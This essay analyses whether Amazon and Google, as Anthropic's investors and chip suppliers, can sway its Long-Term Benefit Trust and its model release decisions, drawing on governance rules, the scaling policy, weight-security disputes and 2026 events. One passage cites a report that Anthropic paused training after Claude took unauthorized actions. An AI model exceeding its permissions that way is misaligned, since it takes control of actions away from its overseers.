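The trustees own no shares, which protects them from one kind of pressure. If a dispute with Amazon cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, a shareholder with $50 million of stock would lose $5 million, while a trustee would lose nothing. The directors they elect, who vote on the company's decisions, may be more exposed. Anthropic's 2023 announcement points out that companies often pay directors in shares, which encourages them to care about the price.

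Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, argued in earlier work with Lucian Bebchuk that directors' pay and careers lead them to favour shareholders, whatever a company promises other groups. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, discusses with him what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. The Trust removes one of the usual pressures on directors, since shareholders cannot vote the Class T directors out, but it does not change what Anthropic needs from its suppliers.

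Trustees could replace a frightened director with a braver one, but the new director would face the same shortage of chips. More chip suppliers would help the Trust with this problem more than any change to its rules would.

### What the trustees know

The trustees also need to know when a supplier is applying pressure. They have no staff inside Amazon or Google and must rely on Anthropic for most of their information about its negotiations.

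Under the 2023 agreement, trustees could request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic could refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Amazon and Google are both customers and suppliers of Anthropic. If Amazon discussed chip supplies and its own use of Claude in the same negotiation, Anthropic's managers might have grounds to withhold part of the negotiation record from the trustees.

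The broad right to information is still useful. A trustee who suspected that Google had made its supply of chips depend on a board appointment could ask for the emails, and managers would need a reason to refuse. But trustees would not know what to ask for unless they already suspected something. The advance notices may not alert them either, because they cover particular major actions, and a conversation with a supplier is unlikely to be one.

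The Trust's directors are probably its best source of information. They see board papers, can question managers directly, and have a reason to keep the trustees' confidence. One of the four seats was empty for months and one trustee was missing, so the Trust had fewer people to notice a problem than its design allows.

### Too weak or too strong

Stein-Perlman worried that shareholders could remove the Trust's powers too easily. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, described the opposite danger to Fortune (2026), citing the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought that company in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. Ben & Jerry's later announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and several US states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in protest. Fried objected that the board members could harm Unilever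 without limit and that Unilever could not easily remove them.

Letting others override the trustees answers Fried's objection that four people who appoint their own successors can do lasting damage through bad judgment. But it raises Stein-Perlman's objection that the Trust is then only as strong as those people allow. Anthropic accepted that risk, and by Mowshowitz's account it trusts its co-founders and employees to decide when the trustees have gone wrong.

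This protects better against Amazon and Google than a vote of all shareholders would, but less well against Anthropic's own leaders, whom the Trust is supposed to hold to the company's purpose. The co-founders can argue that they created the Trust voluntarily and let it choose most of the board, and that founders who only wanted power would be unlikely to do that. But employees own shares too, and many would lose money if the directors chosen by the trustees halted a profitable product. They might side with the co-founders for the same financial reasons that people fear would motivate investors.

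In a review of the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the Trust is a real check. He disputes a claim, seemingly from Anthropic's general counsel, about what directors may do when the public's interests conflict with the shareholders'. He argues that a public benefit corporation's board could fire the chief executive and win in court, even if it expected the decision to be very bad for shareholders, as long as it had used a reasonable process to weigh their interests. On this view, the law gives the Trust's directors enough room to act, but it is unclear whether Anthropic expects them to use it.

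Mowshowitz similarly complains that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The current trustees have experience in global health, national security, economics and physics. Christiano, the best-known AI safety researcher among the first trustees, left in 2024. Trustees without a background in AI safety can still judge whether managers are honest and careful, but they may depend more on Anthropic's staff to tell them how dangerous a model is.

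### Microsoft and OpenAI's board

The closest precedent for a large investor defeating such a body is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion but had no board seat or vote, offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board gave in and reinstated Altman within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

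Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI's board without changing the company's rules. Its offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to leave believable, because Microsoft had the money and the chips to let them continue their work elsewhere. The board still had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it would have been left in charge of a company with almost no staff.

Amazon or Google could make a similar offer if the Trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei. Claude already runs on both companies' chips, and Google has a leading AI laboratory. But hiring thousands of people at once would be expensive, and an exodus would destroy much of the value of the bidder's own Anthropic shares. If Google's shares in Anthropic fell by half from the listing price, Google would lose about $74 billion.

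Anthropic's employees would also have less need for such an offer. OpenAI's staff had no vote on the nonprofit board, so threatening to leave was their main way to oppose it. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could stay and vote with the co-founders to change the Trust.

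## Whether the investors can affect which models are released and when

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make most of the final decisions about releasing models, so anyone who wanted to change a release would need to persuade very few people. The board and the Trust would often receive the formal decision only afterwards.

Anthropic decides when to release a model, who may use it, which safeguards come with it and which uses to forbid. It can also keep a model to itself. If an investor persuaded Anthropic to weaken a filter against hacking, the investor would have affected the release even if the model came out on the planned day.

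### Who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, sets out the procedure. Version 3.4 took effect in July. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on its public models and some of its internal ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and make any development or release decisions that depend on it. They then send the report, their decision and staff comments to the board and the Trust.

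Anthropic also briefs the trustees regularly on training, test results and safeguards, so they should know about a strong model before its release. They have no general vote on releases, but they can ask for an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for the reviewers it chooses. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, which rules out Amazon and Google.

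Anthropic's board and the Trust must both approve the risk report if the decision relies heavily on a particular comparison with rivals, in which Anthropic finds that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk but argues that its own model adds little because others offer equally dangerous models. The trustees could therefore gain a veto they normally lack if Anthropic argued that Google was about to release an equally dangerous Gemini.

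Citing the October filing, Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that before each release, a group called the Frontier Red Team studies how the model could help cyberattackers. Managers then decide case by case whether to release, delay, restrict or withhold it, and a board committee on safety and risk helps oversee them. Sharma asks how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement among managers, the board and the Trust, and who makes sure the necessary approvals come before a release.

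Amazon and Google have no role in any of these steps. They also seem unable to go to court to make the trustees intervene. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year, and Class N shares have no general vote.

### Computing capacity that arrives late or early

Amazon or Google could delay a Claude model by delivering chips late. Anthropic needs a large block of chips to train a new model, and it already uses most of what it has. Google would gain more than Amazon from a delay, since customers waiting for a new Claude might try Google's model, Gemini.

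A supplier can use its control over chips to delay a Claude release more easily than to force one. Early delivery lets Anthropic train a model sooner but does not oblige it to release the model. To force out a finished model that Anthropic wanted to hold back, a supplier would have to threaten Anthropic's future computing capacity, which is the hold-up problem again.

A chip shortage can also affect a release without anyone intending it. Large models usually need more computing for each answer, so a company short of chips may postpone a new model or offer it to only a few customers. No public source shows Amazon or Google withholding computing capacity to delay a Claude model.

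### Terms on the cloud marketplaces

Cloud companies can use marketplace contracts to affect launch dates. The FTC found that at least one unnamed developer had agreed to launch on its investor's cloud first. If Anthropic had a similar agreement with Amazon, Amazon could delay a new Claude model everywhere by not getting its Bedrock service ready. Such a clause would not force Anthropic to release a model it wanted to keep back.

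Amazon and Google usually gain from getting new Claude models early and with few restrictions, because they earn fees on the sales. They might also pass on complaints from large customers that Claude refuses too many requests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy offers some protection against such pressure, since the Responsible Scaling Officer must check that major contracts, including deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy.

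Amazon has been slow to add some Claude features to Bedrock, as an earlier section described, but the delays affected Bedrock's customers and not what Anthropic released elsewhere. If Amazon or Google threatened not to list a new Claude model, the threat would be weak because many customers could get the model from a competing cloud. Anthropic says in the statement published by GIC that Claude is available on all three of the largest clouds.

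### Funding tied to revenue

Google's last $10 billion depends on Anthropic's revenue, which gives Anthropic a small reason to release models sooner. Delaying a release by 90 days would probably postpone the payment without cancelling it. At 5% interest a year, waiting three months for $10 billion would cost Anthropic about $125 million, though it also wouldn't issue the shares or notes until the money arrived. Because Anthropic blacked out the targets, outsiders can't check whether it ever timed a launch to meet one.

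### Private persuasion

An investor can also call the chief executive and try to persuade him. Amazon and Google both had formal rights to consult Anthropic's managers in 2024, but the companies hardly need these rights, because their engineers work with Anthropic's every day. Persuasion is easy and leaves little record. It can also be useful. If Amazon's security staff found a serious flaw in a new model and asked Anthropic to wait, most people would want Anthropic to listen.

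A concession to an investor that made a model much less safe would be difficult to hide inside the company. Anthropic promises to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, to let staff report breaches anonymously, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. Some of those employees might notice if a safeguard were removed without good reason, but they would be less likely to notice a two-week change in a launch date or a small change to the usage rules.

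### Model weights in the investors' data centres

To answer customers' requests from an Amazon or Google data centre, Anthropic has to put a copy of Claude's weights there. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that this probably broke Anthropic's own security promises. The post by Habryka (2025), *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, makes the case in four steps:

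1. The scaling policy then in force promised strong protection against theft by several kinds of attacker, including "corporate espionage teams".
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude in many regions, so the weights must be in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could copy the weights from a machine's memory without too much difficulty.

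Habryka did not call the arrangement reckless. The complaint was that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies the same protections in its partners' clouds as everywhere else and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said instead that the policy did not cover this threat. In May 2025 Anthropic had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers it promised to stop (Anthropic, 2026). The policy defined them as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

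The dispute then shifted to whether a Google executive is an insider at Anthropic. Habryka thought most readers would take the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people with the relevant access, and that counting the cloud companies' employees would raise the number to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, but he conceded that the policy's wording was broader than that and said he would push for a clearer version.

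They also disagreed about how likely theft was. Karnofsky did not think the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. When the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain, Habryka answered with a hypothetical case in which 30% of a company's value depends on having the best model, stealing the weights makes it 10 percentage points more likely to have the best model, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is then 3% of the company's value, so the theft pays unless getting caught would destroy more than 30% of that value.

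That calculation leaves out the risk of prison for the executives involved, which Hodak also raised. Amazon and Google would also reduce the value of their own holdings in Anthropic, worth about $308 billion at the listing price. No attempt is publicly known.

Theft of a model's weights could undermine a decision by Anthropic to hold the model back, though it would not let an investor choose what Anthropic releases. If Anthropic trained a dangerous model in Amazon's data centre and never sold it, the weights would still be on Amazon's machines.

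Hosting also gives the investors a lawful way to affect timing. When Anthropic postponed training its next model in November 2026, it planned to use some of the time to improve protection of the weights. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, lists "highly restricted computing clusters" among the measures. If Anthropic puts those clusters in Amazon's or Google's buildings, it needs that company's help, and the company could prolong the delay by working slowly.

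The current policy suggests one way to reduce the concern about theft. It recommends that the whole industry defend against very capable attackers once AI can automate research, but exempts companies under a credible common safety regime from having to treat each other as threats. If Google and Anthropic both joined such a regime, Anthropic could follow these recommendations without defending its weights against Google.

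### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to give to ordinary users, a decision Maguire discusses in *Fail Safe*. Anthropic offered early access to "defenders" instead, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic Delays Mythos Preview, Offers Early Access to Defenders*. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic wanted people who maintain important software to fix those flaws before attackers could find them.

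Anthropic named Amazon's cloud business and Google as launch partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. They could use, and learn from, a competitor's strongest model before the public could. This is weak evidence of special treatment for shareholders, because Apple and the bank JPMorganChase were launch partners too. Much of the internet also runs on Amazon's and Google's systems, which made both companies obvious choices for the programme.

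The restriction cost both investors money, since they could not sell the model widely on their marketplaces. No public source shows that either asked for the restriction or objected to it.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, a later internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses Model 2 alongside Mythos 5, so under the policy the board and the Trust should have received that assessment. Amazon and Google earn no fees on a model that customers cannot buy, though Anthropic may use it in its own research.

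### The Pentagon dispute

The clearest test of Anthropic's usage rules came early in 2026, when the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the department would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and said that companies working with the military could no longer do business with Anthropic.

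Amazon and Google both work with the military, so if the ban had applied as widely as Hegseth described, they might have had to stop supplying Anthropic with computing power. The government could then have used Anthropic's dependence on its investors against it, whatever the investors wanted.

The formal order in March was narrower. Amazon, Google and Microsoft said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to the department. A federal court ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind.

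Reuters reported in March that some investors were urging Anthropic to calm the dispute, and that Dario Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. This is the closest public case to an investor trying to influence a release decision. It is unclear what Jassy said, and the fact that they talked does not show that he demanded anything. Anthropic kept both bans and sued the government.

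The episode suggests that Amazon could not dictate Anthropic's usage rules, or chose not to try. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if Amazon's and Anthropic's interests conflicted, because Amazon and Google had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic and sold its models, so they had good reasons to want it to survive the dispute.

### The delays in autumn 2026

Anthropic slowed parts of its own work twice that autumn. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and paused work on new features. Each team had to meet security conditions before its members could return to their old jobs.

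On 30 November, 11 days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text.) Anthropic wanted more time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The stated aim was to hold the company "to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

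Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. At the listing price, a rise of that size would add about $11 billion to Amazon's stake and $10 billion to Google's. Investors may have liked the delay because they thought it lowered the risk of a disaster or of harsh regulation.

Shareholders may also have been reacting to rumours, spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had found a way to defeat some encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, Nolan reports, and some experts dismissed some of the claims as probably overblown or based on wrong information. One morning's trading therefore cannot show how shareholders feel about delays, but it does not support the idea that shareholders always punish them.

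### Why the lack of evidence proves little

No public source shows that Amazon or Google has pressed Anthropic to release, delay, restrict or withhold a model. This is only slightly reassuring, because successful pressure would probably stay secret. The companies negotiate supply contracts in private, and Anthropic's scaling policy lets it remove information from public risk reports if a contract with another company requires the removal. Anthropic's managers might also drop a plan before either supplier asked for anything.

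An example with invented numbers shows how this silence should affect a reasonable estimate. Suppose an observer initially sees a 20% chance that one of the investors has changed a release decision, and a 30% chance that any such change would be public by now. Out of 100 possible worlds, 20 contain such a change, and it is still secret in 14 of those. The absence of reports rules out the other six, so the probability that a change has occurred is 14 in 94, or about 15%, only five percentage points below the initial estimate.

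Criticism from former employees makes the lack of reports of investor influence somewhat more informative. Nolan writes that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that Jacob Coxon, who resigned over safety, spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day of the listing. These critics have little reason to protect Amazon or Google, yet the complaints Nolan describes are about Anthropic pushing the industry toward AI that improves itself, not about the cloud companies' influence.

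The record is also short, because Anthropic signed its largest contracts with the two companies in 2026 and has been publicly listed only since November.

### A 90-day delay

Sharma proposes that boards, before approving any launch, ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay to find out whether caution would cause a financial crisis. The same exercise shows what Amazon and Google would have at stake in such a delay.

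Suppose Anthropic has finished a strong new model and wants to delay its release by 90 days for more tests. Its revenue grew by about $5 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, a rise of 45% by Mowshowitz's figures. If revenue would otherwise grow by the same amount in the next quarter, with half of that growth coming from the new model, the delay would cost about $2.5 billion in sales.

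Most of the other assumptions follow earlier examples. Every model costs $30 to serve per $100 of sales. The marketplaces would have handled $1 billion (40%) of the $2.5 billion in lost sales and kept 35% of that $1 billion as fees. Amazon accounts for half of those marketplace sales, and Google and Microsoft for a quarter each. Customers instead spend 20% of the $2.5 billion on Gemini and 2% on Nova. Anthropic's own lost profit is $1.4 billion after subtracting the serving costs and fees it would have paid.

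| Effect of the delay | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Lost marketplace fees | −$175 million | −$88 million |
| Share of Anthropic's lost profit | −$204 million | −$188 million |
| Extra profit on Nova or Gemini | +$35 million | +$350 million |
| **Total** | **−$344 million** | **+$74 million** |

On these assumptions, Amazon would prefer an early release, while Google would slightly prefer the delay. Google gains from the delay whenever Gemini picks up more than about 16% of the lost sales. The two companies might therefore want opposite things from Anthropic, although people often speak of them as one group.

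A change in Anthropic's share price could easily outweigh all of this. A 5% fall would reduce the value of Amazon's stake by about $8 billion and Google's by about $7 billion. But the price rose when the November delay happened, so neither company could be sure which way it would move.

Anthropic can afford the delay, since the $1.4 billion is about half a percent of its cash. It would owe Amazon and Google almost $7 billion in minimum payments for those 90 days with or without the delay. If customers who accounted for a fifth of the lost sales left for good, Anthropic would lose another $1.1 billion of profit a year, bringing the two-year total to about $3.6 billion, including the first 90 days.

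If Amazon tries to stop the delay, its threat works only if *p* × *H* > *G*, as in the earlier test. *G*, Anthropic's loss from giving in, is the value of the delay minus its cost. If Anthropic thinks the extra tests lower the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point, the delay is worth $5 billion to it. The delay costs $3.6 billion, so *G* is $1.4 billion.

Amazon could threaten to cut off Anthropic's computing, which would cost Anthropic about $1.8 billion in the first quarter, according to the estimate in an earlier section. But Amazon would be giving up a contract worth at least $110 billion to save $344 million, so Anthropic might put the probability *p* that Amazon would carry out the threat at only 2%. Anthropic's expected loss would then be $36 million, far too little to change its mind.

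A milder threat is more effective. If Amazon hinted that Anthropic's next request for extra chips would go to the back of the queue, the harm might be only $600 million, but there might be a 50% chance that Anthropic would believe the hint. The expected harm would then be $300 million, still much less than $1.4 billion.

The result changes when the decision is close. If the extra tests lower the chance of a disaster by only 0.75 percentage points, the delay is worth $3.75 billion and *G* falls to $150 million. The mild threat would then succeed, though the drastic one would still fail. Investors' pressure would therefore matter most when Anthropic was nearly undecided, which is also when outsiders would find it hardest to detect.

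These sums include only the harm to Anthropic. A public benefit corporation should also count the harm to everyone else, which would make *G* larger and a threat less likely to work. Google would have no reason to make a threat, since it gains from the delay.

### Rivals, public shareholders and Anthropic's own policy

Competition puts more pressure on Anthropic's release dates than its investors do. In the 90-day example, Anthropic loses $3.6 billion because customers can go elsewhere, which is twelve times the value of Amazon's mild threat. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling even a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects and expects them to make up some of the lost time.

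Anthropic also has its own reasons to stay ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can raise safety standards across the industry by showing that careful practices are possible, and that this works better from the lead. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". Someone with these views could rush a release without any pressure from Amazon or Google.

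Anthropic's scaling policy has moved in the same direction. The first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has said that it cannot promise to follow its strictest recommendations if other companies do not. It reasons that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic can still choose to pause.

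Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. That was slightly too strong, because Anthropic did slow down alone with the November delay, but only for a period it could partly make up. Its other new measure, similarly modest, is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

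Public shareholders have little formal power to hurry a release, since the co-founders can outvote them. But they can sell their shares, and a falling price would reduce the wealth of employees, many of whom own shares, and make it more expensive to hire and to buy other companies. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She expects competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, to tempt companies to loosen their safeguards. Losing sales to competitors would hurt shareholders too, so they would mostly add to the pressure from rivals.

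Google competes with Anthropic, and this gives it more influence over Anthropic's releases than its shares do. Under its scaling policy, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it promises to delay for as long as it takes to make a strong case that the model is safe. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so Google could end it by announcing a comparable Gemini model.

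Google could also delay Anthropic's releases. If all the companies with such models can show strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match them and to delay its own models until it has done so. Google could therefore affect when Claude models come out by changing how fast and how carefully it develops Gemini, even if it owned no shares in Anthropic.
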